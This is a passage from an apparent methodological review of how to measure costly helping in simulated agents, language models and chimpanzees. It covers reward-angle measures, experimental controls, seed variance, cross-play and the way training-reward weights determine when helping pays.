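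Testing one trained agent at several costs is different from training a new agent at each cost. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) took the second approach in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, using simulated robots that could keep the reward for a food item or share it among the seven others in their group. They evolved 20 separate populations for each combination of five cost-to-benefit ratios and five levels of relatedness. Sharing became common only where relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. This is strong evidence about which behaviour evolves at each cost, but no robot faced a change in cost, and an agent trained at a single cost may keep helping at a higher one out of habit.

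Researchers can also raise the price of helping by lowering the benefit to the recipient. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game in which a language model divides $100 but the other player receives only a quarter of what the model gives up, so giving the other player $1 costs the model $4. If the model gives less under this rule, the reason may be the higher price or the recipient's smaller gain from each gift.

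### Testing measures on agents with known targets

In most simulated games, agents don't hand over tokens, so researchers count behaviour that seems to help the group, such as cleaning a river or leaving an apple on a tree. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to check whether such measures work, using agents whose preferences the researchers had set.

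They described these preferences with an angle, borrowed from psychologists' work on social value orientation, which is a measure of how someone divides gains between self and others. The reward angle describes how the rewards in a group actually turned out:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the other agents / the agent's own reward)

An agent has an angle of 0° if it gets all the reward, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it earns nothing while they earn something. McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle and reduced its training reward when the observed angle missed the target. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The games were Cleanup, in which agents clean a river, and HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch never regrows once agents eat its last apple.

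To check the measure, McKee and colleagues took one high-performing population in each game, with target angles averaging 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. Observed angles rose with target angles, by about 1.5 degrees per degree of target in HarvestPatch and 2.1 in Cleanup. But the observed angles were generally lower than the targets, which the researchers took to mean that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. The measure therefore tended to rank the agents correctly but exaggerate the differences between them, and an observed angle of 60° would not mean that an agent's target was 60°.

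Four kinds of behaviour also increased with the target angle:

| Behaviour | Game | Change per 10° of target | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the last apple in a patch (score from 0 to 1) | HarvestPatch | +0.065 | 0.006 |
| Distance kept from other agents | HarvestPatch | +0.05 | 0.016 |
| Pollution cleaned per episode | Cleanup | +16.8 | 0.001 |
| Apples in view when leaving to clean | Cleanup | +0.28 | < 0.001 |

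The score for sparing apples has the denominator problem described at the start of this section. An agent scores 1 if it eats no last apples during an episode, and it loses more for eating them early than late. An agent that spared all twenty last apples it found therefore gets the same score as one that never found any. Agents with higher targets also stayed farther away from others, so they may have faced this choice more or less often than other agents. A score per opportunity would divide the number of last apples an agent spared by the number it could have eaten.

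The amount of pollution an agent cleans up measures its contribution but not what it gave up to make it. An agent gives up more by cleaning when the orchard is full of apples than when it is empty. The number of apples in view when an agent leaves for the river comes closer to measuring self-cost, because the agent could have gone after those apples instead. This number's link with the target angle was just as strong after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went to the river.

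These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable case in which training had rewarded the agents for reaching their targets. The experiment therefore shows that the measures can detect a preference that designers deliberately trained. Most of the targets also lay between 60° and 90°, so the test included hardly any selfish agents.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) covered a wider range of targets, from −15° to 90°, in the mushroom game that Willis and colleagues later analysed. The choice to help is easier to see in this game because, besides red mushrooms that reward the eater and green ones whose reward is shared, there are blue ones that reward only the other agents and leave the eater unable to move for 15 steps. Agents with high targets ate relatively more of the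 green and blue mushrooms. Agents with low or negative targets ate red ones and even orange ones, which take 0.1 points from the eater and can destroy red mushrooms. But the share of each colour eaten also depends on what is growing nearby. If an agent has only blue mushrooms around it, eating them is weak evidence of its preferences.

### Why a poor player can look generous

The reward angle has the same weakness as the score Wang and colleagues used in Harvest, because it compares an agent's reward with other agents' rewards rather than with what the agent could have earned. Suppose the other agents collect 20 apples each on average. A skilled selfish agent that collects 60 has an angle of about 18°. An agent that keeps walking into walls and collects 2 has an angle of about 84°, close to that of a perfect altruist, though it has helped nobody. Calculating self-cost distinguishes this clumsy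 agent from an altruist, because the clumsy agent never passes up an apple it knows how to get.

The opposite error is to mistake an altruistic agent for a selfish one. McKee and colleagues trained some populations in which every agent had a target of 90°, meaning that it was trained to prefer that all the reward go to others. Some agents still had to receive the reward, and while most worked for the group, a few collected nearly all the apples, against their trained preference. Their reward angles would have made them look selfish, even though they had the same target as the rest.

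### Group outcomes

Total reward and equality scores for the same populations provide little information about individual choices, because neither can be used to identify an agent that gave anything up. In HarvestPatch, populations of selfish agents earned a combined reward of 588 on average, while populations of altruistic agents, with 90° targets, earned 1,553. The selfish populations scored 0.90 for equality and the altruistic ones 0.29, on a scale from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

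In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) measured work as well as reward. They trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. For each pair, they reported the total reward, the total amount of cleaning, and how equally the two agents shared each. Their method rewarded agents for a mix of altruism and fairness. They compared these agents with others trained on their individual reward, on the pair's average reward, or on a reward that penalizes inequality.

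| Training reward | Reward per step | Equality of reward | Cleaning per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Pairs trained on their average reward cleaned almost as much as pairs trained with the new method, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples. The total amount of cleaning doesn't show this, so adding a measure of how the agents divided the work is an improvement.

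The four measures still don't show whether an agent's work benefited its partner or itself. In one hypothetical pair, one agent cleans for 100 steps and the other collects all 100 apples. In another, one agent does all the cleaning and collects all the apples while its partner stands idle. All four measures have the same values for both pairs. To distinguish them, a researcher has to report each agent's reward and work separately.

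Wei and colleagues called an agent a "cleaner" if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times in an episode, and a "free rider" otherwise. In all ten runs with agents trained only on their own reward, one of the two agents became a cleaner, so the label doesn't show that an agent gave up any of its own reward by cleaning. The definition also counts cleaning actions that hit dry ground, whereas McKee and colleagues counted only the pollution an agent removed.

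How equally agents share work is also different from how much weight they give to others' rewards. As Wei and colleagues made the agents weigh their partner's reward more heavily, the agents at first split the cleaning more equally. But when the agents gave almost no weight to their own reward, the split of both cleaning and reward became far less equal.

### Training runs as the unit of analysis

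If a claim is about a training method, its confidence intervals should be calculated from separate training runs rather than from episodes. Training starts from random settings and involves random events, so two runs of the same method can produce agents that behave very differently. A researcher can easily record thousands of episodes from one run, but these describe that run's agents more precisely without giving any information about what the next run would produce.

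Suppose five training runs produce agents with costly-help rates of 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% and 10%, each measured over 1,000 opportunities. The average is 42%. Treating all 5,000 opportunities as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 43%. Treating each run as one data point gives an interval of 0% to 96%, and only this interval reflects the uncertainty about the training method.

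In Wei and colleagues' experiment on the ordinary version of Cleanup, six of the ten runs with their method ended with both agents cleaning, and four ended with one cleaner and one free rider. Someone who trained a single pair would have seen only one of these patterns, however many episodes they recorded. Even with ten runs, a 95% interval for the share that end with both agents cleaning runs from about 26% to 88%.

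Reinforcement-learning researchers have known for years that results can depend on the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment in which ten runs on a simulated running task differed only in their seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results were significantly different.

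Recommendations on the number of runs vary widely. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends 10, and reports that papers using a popular StarCraft II test tended to have only about 5. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls 5 runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and warns that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. *Position* (2024) found that 95% intervals computed by resampling the observed runs, a common method, became trustworthy only with about 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Measuring helping rates may well require numbers at the upper end of this range, because small samples can mislead when some runs settle into helping and others into not helping. The three runs in Madhushani and colleagues' experiments are very few by these standards.

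An average with a confidence interval can also hide large differences between runs. In the example with five runs, no agent helps at a rate close to the 42% average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends plotting individual runs, and reporting tolerance intervals when the behaviour of each agent matters. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a given share of individual agents, whereas a confidence interval describes uncertainty about their average.

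The 30 agents in each of McKee and colleagues' populations adapted to one another throughout training, so each population is a single independent run. Their analysis accounted for the same agents appearing in many episodes, but it could not show how much the results would differ in another population. The p-values for sparing apples and cleaning the river therefore apply only to the two populations they examined.

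If the claim is about only one trained agent, the researcher doesn't need more training runs, and the data are the agent's separate opportunities to help. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, each model gave 51 answers, three to each of 17 scenarios. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't add a new opportunity to help.

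## Which controls rule out other explanations?

A high rate of costly help can have causes unrelated to the recipient. Suppose an agent loses 2 points and gives a partner 5 each time it presses a button, and it presses the button in 42% of trials. Researchers then remove the partner, change nothing else, and find that the agent still presses in 38% of trials. Only 4 percentage points of its pressing depend on having someone to help, so the other 38 need a different explanation.

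Even the 4-point difference may be due to chance. With 1,000 trials in each condition, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. A researcher would need about 2,350 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Taking the partner away tests only some of the other explanations. The table pairs each one with a comparison that can expose it.

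| Other explanation | Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Habit, or attraction to an object | Remove the recipient, or make help useless to it | The agent keeps "helping" |
| Error or exploration | Random and untrained policies, and the trained policy without random actions | Random policies help as often, or the trained agent stops helping |
| Incompetence | The same choice with nobody else affected | The agent often misses the larger own payoff |
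| Reciprocity, reputation or fear of punishment | Anonymous partners, scripted partners and known last rounds | The agent stops helping when the partner can't respond |
| A routine learned with copies of itself | Partners from other training runs | The agent helps unfamiliar partners less |
| Escape from a cost per step | Remove the step cost, or keep charging it after the agent leaves | The agent stops leaving |
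| An own payoff that seems already lost | The same choice with that payoff clearly within reach | The agent stops helping |

### Taking the recipient away

The absent-recipient control is modelled on animal research. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) gave 18 chimpanzees a choice between two options. Both gave the chooser the same food, but only one also delivered an identical portion to the neighbouring enclosure. That enclosure held a familiar group member in some sessions and was empty in others. A chimpanzee that wanted its neighbour to eat should have chosen to deliver the second portion more often when the neighbour was there.

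None of the 18 chimpanzees picked the option that fed both animals significantly more often, in the statistical sense, when they had a neighbour than when the other enclosure was empty. The seven in Louisiana picked it in 58% of trials with a neighbour and 56% without one. The eleven in Texas picked it in 48% of trials in both conditions. Without the empty-enclosure sessions, someone could have read the 58% as a mild preference for sharing.

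The side on which the food appeared affected the Louisiana chimpanzees' choices more than a neighbour's presence did. The odds of choosing the option that fed both animals were 95% higher when it was on the right, but only 11% higher when a neighbour was present, a difference well within chance. Silk and colleagues had balanced the positions across trials, so a preference for one side could not be mistaken for generosity. The chimpanzees also chose the option that fed both more often as the experiment went on, with or without a neighbour. If all the sessions with a neighbour had come after those without one, this drift would have looked like a response to the neighbour. Tests on simulated agents need the same precautions, such as swapping the positions of the helpful and unhelpful buttons and mixing the order of the conditions.

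The chimpanzees gave up nothing by choosing the helpful option in the main test, so a positive result would not have shown self-costly helping. The test was still a sensible place to start, because an animal that won't help when it loses nothing is unlikely to help when it loses something. Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, later tested two populations with a small cost, and the chimpanzees did not take the opportunity to feed group members.

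Comparison with an empty enclosure can also detect spite, because a spiteful chimpanzee would send food to the other enclosure less often when it was occupied. University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* describes two further experiments in which chimpanzees showed no tendency to help or to be spiteful.

A test can fail to find a difference that exists. Silk and colleagues calculated only a 3.5% chance that their Louisiana tests would miss a 15% difference in all seven chimpanzees. If the tests were equally sensitive for each animal, the chance of missing it in any given chimpanzee was about 62%. The experiment was therefore good at detecting a preference that all the chimpanzees shared, but it could easily have missed one generous individual. With simulated agents, researchers can reduce this risk by running thousands of trials per agent. They can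 also train another agent to value its partner's points and check that the test detects this.

Removing the recipient changes what a trained agent observes. An agent that never encountered an empty room in training may behave strangely in one, so its failure to press the button there would be weak evidence of whether it was helping before. A second version of the control keeps the recipient in place but makes the help useless, for example because the recipient is already free or the door is already open.

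In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to increase the number of positions another agent, the leader, could reach. In one scenario, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. In another, the door was always open, so the leader needed no help. A helper that still goes to the switch when the door is open is probably responding to the switch rather than to the leader's need.

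In the open-door scenario, the helper also harmed the leader under some settings that made it look only a short way ahead, because it stood in the entrance to the apple's corridor and blocked the leader's path. The helper could not collect the apple itself and had no payoff of its own at stake, so neither scenario measured self-costly help. A researcher could make helping self-costly by putting food for the helper at the other end of the room.

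### Accidents and incompetence

Random actions can produce a high helping rate when each opportunity lasts many steps. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, agents had eight actions and acted randomly on one step in ten, so they took any given action by accident on about one step in 80. If one of those actions pressed a help button and an agent stood beside it for 50 steps, the agent would press it by accident at least once in about 47% of opportunities.

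A policy that chooses every action at random gives a baseline for how often an agent helps others at its own expense by accident. An untrained network gives a different baseline, because its initial weights may make it favour the same action almost everywhere. If that action is the helpful one, the network will look very generous, so it makes sense to test several untrained networks with different initial weights.

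The other comparison makes the trained agent deterministic, so that it always takes the action it rates most highly. If it still helps, random exploration wasn't the cause. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret. A policy that helps with a probability of 40% and otherwise refuses will never help once it is deterministic, while one that helps with a probability of 51% will always help. Researchers should therefore report the helping rate with and without random choice.

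Training can change how an agent moves even when it gives the agent no reason to help, so experiments need a baseline for this effect. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained three helpers to increase a leader's choices, then tested whether they could protect the leader from pursuers in a game of tag. They compared these helpers with random helpers, no helpers, and helpers trained only to stay inside the playing area. This last group had learned to control their movements, but nothing rewarded them for protecting the leader. The pursuers caught the leader less often with the helpers trained to increase its choices than in any of the three comparisons.

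A random partner also gives a baseline for the recipient's benefit. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the leader earned 4% of the normalized reward with a random partner and 94% with a cooperative one. The difference measures how much the leader depended on its partner.

Ruling out incompetence requires a different test. An agent may give up 2 points because it can't tell which option gives it the larger payoff. To check this, a researcher can offer it the same two payoffs when its choice affects no one else. If it takes the larger one nearly every time, it can evidently tell them apart and obtain the one it picks.

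Silk and colleagues checked whether the chimpanzees in Texas were choosing at random. In some trials, one option fed only the chooser and the other delivered food only to the neighbouring enclosure. When that enclosure was empty, the chimpanzees fed themselves in 105 of the 114 trials in which they made a choice. They were paying attention to their own food, so random choice alone does not explain their lack of interest in the neighbour's food.

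With a neighbour present, the same check tested costly help, because feeding the neighbour meant going without food. The chimpanzees gave up their own food no more often with a neighbour present (7 of 113 choices, 6%) than with nobody there (9 of 114, 8%). However, they failed to respond in many other trials, so these numbers are less certain than they seem.

As a further control, Johnson and Obradovich used two versions of the task that tested whether language models would maximize their own tokens. In one, the model wrote how many tokens to accept, so the best answer was the largest number on offer. In the other, it wrote how many to refuse, so the best answer was zero. A model that just copied a number from the prompt could do well in one version but not in both.

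| Model | Took the most tokens when accepting | Took the most tokens when refusing |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0.4% | 64% |
| text-babbage-001 | 37% | 0.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 31% |
| text-davinci-003 | 87% | 98% |

If text-ada-001 had been tested only with the refusing version, it would have looked fairly self-interested, when it was probably just writing zeros. When asked to share tokens, it gave exactly 1 in 95% of its choices, however many it had, which looks more like a fixed response than a decision about how much to give.

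An agent may also understand its own payoff without understanding what its action does for the recipient. Silk and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the chimpanzees had many chances to watch their neighbours eat. To test this in a simulated agent, a researcher could let the helper walk into the recipient's room after pressing the button and eat the food there. If it then presses the button much more often, it has learned where the food goes. If it doesn't, it may refuse to press the button for a partner because it doesn't understand that doing so feeds the partner.

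### Partners that might respond

Helping is not self-costly if the partner later returns at least as much reward as the agent gave up, or if refusing would bring a punishment larger than that loss. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to change what the partner can do or what the agent can learn about the partner.

Anonymous partners make it harder for an agent to gain from a good reputation. The environment can hide each partner's identity, shuffle partners between episodes and carry no record from one episode to the next. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used part of this method when training teams of language-model agents. They gave each agent a new name in every episode, drawn at random from 64 names, and shuffled the order in which it saw its teammates. They did this to stop agents from learning rules tied to particular names, but it would also stop an agent from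 rewarding or avoiding a partner it had met before. Anonymity doesn't prevent repayment within an episode, so each pair should also have only one chance to help.

Scripted partners allow a more direct test. One partner always returns favours and the other never does, but both behave identically until the helper has made its choice. If the agent can observe a partner's earlier behaviour, it should first see enough to tell the two apart. If it then helps only the partner that repays, its helping depends on repayment.

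Researchers need a separate script for the partner to test for fear of punishment, because an agent may help a partner that never returns favours just to avoid being attacked. In a game where agents attack with a beam, researchers can disable the partner's beam and make this visible to the helper. If the agent then stops helping, fear of punishment is a better explanation than concern for the partner. "Fear" here means only that training linked refusing to help with a later loss.

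A known last round can serve as a control for reciprocity only if the agent can observe that the round is the last and has trained on enough last rounds to learn what they mean. An agent that can't see a round counter will behave the same way in the last round as in any other, so its helping there is not evidence for or against reciprocity. The best comparison uses two situations that differ only in what the counter shows.

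Familiar partners make a positive result harder to interpret than a negative one. Silk and colleagues tested chimpanzees with members of their own group and noted that the animals might favour those they cooperated with outside the experiment. If the chimpanzees had helped, this wider relationship could have explained it. They did not help even familiar partners, which strengthens the negative result. Agents that have trained together for millions of steps may also help each other because of their shared history, and anyone who claims that they help selflessly has to rule this out.

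All these tests can miss the effects of reciprocity during training, because researchers usually freeze an agent's policy before testing it. If the agent's training partners always returned favours and it can't tell from its observations that its test partner won't, it will continue to help. This help is costly during the test, but reciprocity still explains how the agent learned to give it. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to train new agents with partners that never repay.

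### Copies and unfamiliar partners

In many multi-agent experiments, a single network controls every agent, so each agent trains only with copies of itself. The copies receive different observations and take different actions. A helper may learn a routine that works because its partner always waits in a certain place or moves in a certain way. It may then look ready to help anyone when it has only learned a routine that works with its copy.

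Sharing weights doesn't by itself make agents help one another. Jha and colleagues gave each of four copies of a language model a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. When every copy received the same team reward, teams succeeded in 93% of attempts. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, they succeeded in 13%. Sending its own number helps only an agent's teammates, and many of the individually rewarded agents eventually stopped doing it. The recipients were copies in both cases, so the reward changed the behaviour.

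Jha and colleagues also had teams search a branching set of rooms for an exit, and individual rewards worked about as well as the team reward. They argue that this is because any agent can find the exit alone, so its teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. Habit may also have contributed, because the searching agents had imitated scripted explorers that reported their routes before reinforcement learning began, while the agents in the number task had not imitated anyone. Each condition had only one training run, so the contrast between the two tasks is suggestive at best.

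To find out whether an agent helps only its copies, a researcher can pair it with agents from other training runs, a method called cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used cross-play as an easy test of whether agents could work with humans. If agents trained by the same method in separate runs can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) notes that agents trained on cooperative games with their own copies often struggle with unfamiliar partners.

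The usual measure can be adapted to helping. Let Hᵢⱼ be the costly-help rate when the helper comes from run i and the recipient from run j. Then:

familiarity gap = average of Hᵢᵢ − average of Hᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

Suppose agents help copies in 60% of opportunities and unfamiliar partners in 20%, a gap of 40 points. A control with no recipient is still necessary, because if agents press the button in 18% of those trials, an unfamiliar partner's presence raises the rate by only 2 points, and the agents are hardly helping unfamiliar partners at all.

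Ideally, the unfamiliar partners would come from different research teams, but that is expensive. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate runs of the same program are an adequate substitute. They trained 176 policies for a cooperative game called Yokai, using 22 versions of one method with eight runs each. They then discarded the 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 on average with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. Separate runs were therefore a fair substitute in this case, although the experiment covered only one game and one method. Because the agents shared a reward, it also didn't test whether they would help an unfamiliar partner when doing so lowered their own reward.

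Discarding incompetent agents first also matters when measuring help, because an unfamiliar recipient that wanders away from the food will receive little help from anyone. The familiarity gap will then reflect the recipient's lack of skill. A researcher can avoid this by always having the recipient stuck in the same place. The helper then can't tell a copy from an unfamiliar partner by its movements unless it has watched both beforehand. Running the test with and without that viewing period would show whether recognition matters.

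When calculating confidence intervals, Wolski and colleagues also used each run in only one pairing for each version. If each run plays against every other, a few weak runs appear in many pairings and can distort the average. The same rule would suit helping rates, since one very generous or very selfish run could have the same effect.

### Leaving early

An agent can appear to sacrifice itself when it is only avoiding further losses. Suppose an agent can leave a game permanently, which frees a space for its partner. It loses 1 point if it leaves and 0.1 points for every step it stays, and 50 steps remain. Staying would lose it 50 × 0.1 = 5 points, so leaving improves its payoff by 4. Leaving therefore has a self-cost of zero, and staying has a self-cost of 4.

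The result depends on how many steps remain. With 10 steps left, leaving and staying each lose the agent 1 point, and with fewer than 10, leaving has a positive self-cost. If the agent leaves early in an episode but stays near the end, its behavior is what we would expect from the step cost.

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a game with almost the same numbers. A simulated wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for each second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had learned to end its life by running into the rock. If a chase lasts 20 seconds, crashing immediately is the better choice only when the chance of a catch is below 10%. One of the designers blamed insufficient training, and the wolf learned to catch sheep after training for longer. The crash therefore required both a time penalty and a wolf too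 unskilled to earn anything by staying alive. If the game had included a second wolf, the crash might have looked altruistic.

In theory, the sign of the rewards alone can decide whether an agent destroys itself. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions, which gives it a future reward of zero. They proved that the agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. In the usual theory, adding the same amount to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, but here it can change behaviour because the reward after death stays at zero.

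*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls an agent's tendency to end an episode early to escape negative rewards "termination bias". *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks designed to detect it. In both tasks, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The tasks are identical except that every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm that is biased towards ending episodes does well only in the −1 task.

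One control for the sacrifice example is a twin environment in which every step earns 0.1 points instead of losing 0.1. Leaving then means losing 1 point and forgoing another 5, for a self-cost of 6. Researchers have to train new agents for the twin, because most policies don't observe the rules that determine their reward, so changing the step cost after training wouldn't affect their behavior. They could also train agents in a version where the step cost continues after an agent leaves, so that leaving no longer avoids it. Researchers can still test an existing agent with the absent-recipient control, in which no partner needs the space. If the agent leaves just as often there, the partner doesn't explain its departure.

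### When the payoff already seems lost

An agent may also help because it expects to earn no more reward whatever it does. Suppose 10 apples, worth one point each, are behind a gate, and the agent estimates only a 5% chance that the gate will open before the episode ends. It spends the remaining time freeing a trapped partner, and the gate then opens. The agent missed 10 points by helping, but it expected to give up only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If it had estimated the chance at zero, it would have expected to give up nothing.

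If the agent is right that its payoff is lost whatever it does, branching from a saved game to try the alternatives will show a self-cost of zero. The case is harder if the agent is wrong, because its help then has a real self-cost, which the branching method measures correctly, but the agent did not expect a loss when it chose to help. To call the act a willing sacrifice, even in the weakest sense, a researcher would need evidence that the agent's choices take account of what it stood to lose.

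The token cost that Jha and colleagues charged their teams creates a similar situation in the training reward. A successful team earned:

1 − 0.25 × (share of its token allowance used)

Jha and colleagues gave failed teams a reward of zero, however many messages they sent, because penalizing those teams for messages would have rewarded them for quitting early. An additional message that uses 10% of the allowance therefore lowers the reward by 0.025 if the team succeeds and by nothing if it fails. Counting tokens would treat the sacrifice as the same in both cases, even though an agent on a team that is bound to fail loses no reward by sending a message.

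One control offers the agent the same choice when its payoff is clearly within reach, such as with the gate open and the apples nearby. The researcher should first confirm that the agent collects the apples when it is alone. If it helps only when the gate is closed, it probably does so because it can't reach the apples. Varying the chance that the gate will open, and showing the agent that chance, would reveal whether it helps less often as its expected loss grows.

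An agent's internal estimates are of limited use as a control. Some agents estimate the return from every action and take the one with the highest estimate. If such an agent learned only from its own payoff, it always chooses the action it estimates is best for itself, so any real self-cost must come from an error in its estimates. For agents trained on a different reward, the researcher has to train a separate predictor of the agent's own payoff, and this predictor may contain information that the agent doesn't use.

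### A minimal factorial design

A factorial design tests every combination of several conditions, so it can show whether the effect of one depends on another. The smallest useful version for costly help has two levels each of cost, benefit and recipient presence. Pressing a button costs the agent 0 or 2 points and delivers 0 or 5 points to the next room, which either contains a recipient or is empty. As in the chimpanzee experiment, the button delivers its points even when the room is empty, so the machinery works the same way whether or not anyone benefits.

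The table shows how often three invented agents might press the button in the eight combinations.

| Cost | Points delivered | Recipient | Costly helper | Helps only for free | Drawn to the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Absent | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0 | 5 | Absent | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | Present | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0 | 5 | Present | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | Absent | 4% | 4% | 70% |
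| 2 | 5 | Absent | 4% | 4% | 70% |
| 2 | 0 | Present | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | Present | 60% | 5% | 70% |

The agent drawn to the button has the highest costly-help rate in the last row, at 70%, but it presses just as often when nobody benefits. The costly helper pays 2 points often only when a recipient is present and the button gives it something. A single number captures this pattern. With P for the pressing rate at a cost of 2 points:

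recipient-dependent costly help = [P(present, 5) − P(present, 0)] − [P(absent, 5) − P(absent, 0)]

For the costly helper, this is (60 − 5) − (4 − 4) = 55 percentage points, and for the other two agents it is zero. The rows in which the agent can pay 2 points for nothing also test its competence, and the costly helper almost never pays in those rows. Its pressing rate falls from 95% to 60% when helping becomes costly, which suggests that the cost affects its choice. An agent that helped equally often at both costs could still be a costly helper, but only if the other rows showed that it can tell the costs apart.

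The agent must be able to observe the cost, the number of points and the recipient, and its training must have varied each enough for it to learn what they mean. Keeping other conditions fixed can address the remaining explanations. The recipient should be an unfamiliar agent that can't repay or punish, the choice should come in a known last round, and the agent's own points should be easy to collect. There should be no step cost that makes ending the episode worthwhile. Researchers should mix the eight combinations at random and repeat the test on agents from several training runs.

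This design needs many trials to detect a small effect, because the estimate combines four rates instead of two, which doubles its variance for the same number of trials per combination. At pressing rates of around 40%, detecting an effect of 4 points with 80% probability would take about 4,700 trials in each of the four combinations.

A large positive result would support the claim that the agent gives up its own payoff when doing so benefits a recipient. It would not show whether the agent was rewarded for that help in training. An agent trained with partners that helped it in return could also produce this result if it kept helping after they stopped, since it too would help only when a recipient was present and could benefit. An agent that passes the test in a room with one button may still ignore a trapped partner in a game where helping takes a twenty-step walk.

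## What does helping show when the training reward pays for it?

Many agents that might pass such a test learned from a reward that already included the recipient's gain. Whether such an agent helps depends largely on how much weight its designers gave that gain.

### The weight at which helping pays

Suppose a designer trains an agent on a mixture of two payoffs:

training reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other agent's payoff

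If the agent gives up c so that the other gains b, its training reward changes by wb − (1 − w)c. Helping therefore raises the training reward when:

w > c / (b + c)

For a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. An agent with w = 0.25 loses 0.25 points of training reward by helping, while one with w = 0.3 gains 0.1. Willis and colleagues' formula gives the equivalent condition that agents keep less than 5/7 of their own reward. A team reward that sums the payoffs weights them equally, so helping raises it whenever b is larger than c.

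The altruism weight is the ratio of the two weights, λ = w/(1 − w). The condition is then λ > c/b, where c/b is 0.4 in the example. This is Hamilton's rule with λ in place of relatedness.

If training works perfectly, the agent's costly-help rate jumps from 0% to 100% as w passes 2/7. An agent with w = 0.3 then helps as reliably as one with w = 1, whose training reward ignores its own payoff. A rate of 100% with these payoffs therefore shows only that w was above 2/7, which the designer already knew.

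The threshold also depends on the number of agents. Suppose w applies to the average payoff of four other agents. A gain of 5 points for one of them raises the average by only 1.25, so w must exceed 2/3.25, or about 0.62. If the act gives each of them 5 points, as cleaning a shared river might, the threshold is 2/7 again.

### What the older designs make optimal

The table shows when different training rewards favour giving up 2 points so that a partner gains 5, in a two-agent game with a single choice.

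| Training reward | Helping raises it when |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Never |
| Sum of both payoffs | Always |
| Own payoff plus a social value orientation term of strength α and angle φ | α sin φ / (1 + α cos φ) > 0.4 |
| Own payoff minus penalties for inequality | The helper is at least 7 points ahead and loses more than 2/7 of a point per point of lead |
| Own payoff plus gifts from the partner | The partner hands back more than 2 of its 5 points |
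| The partner's range of options | Helping widens that range, whatever happens to the payoffs |

A summed reward is the same whichever agent bears the cost. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) put one agent trained on the group's total reward into Cleanup with three agents each trained on its own reward. The agent trained on the group's total did all the cleaning and earned no reward of its own, like the full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues trained with reward sharing.

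A summed reward doesn't guarantee that agents learn to help, either. Kong and colleagues also tested a hunting game in which each agent leaves after its first catch. Agents trained on the group's total reward did worse in this game than agents trained with the gifts described below. According to the researchers, agents put off hunting because leaving early meant missing the reward from their partners' later catches, and so they probably missed chances to hunt together.

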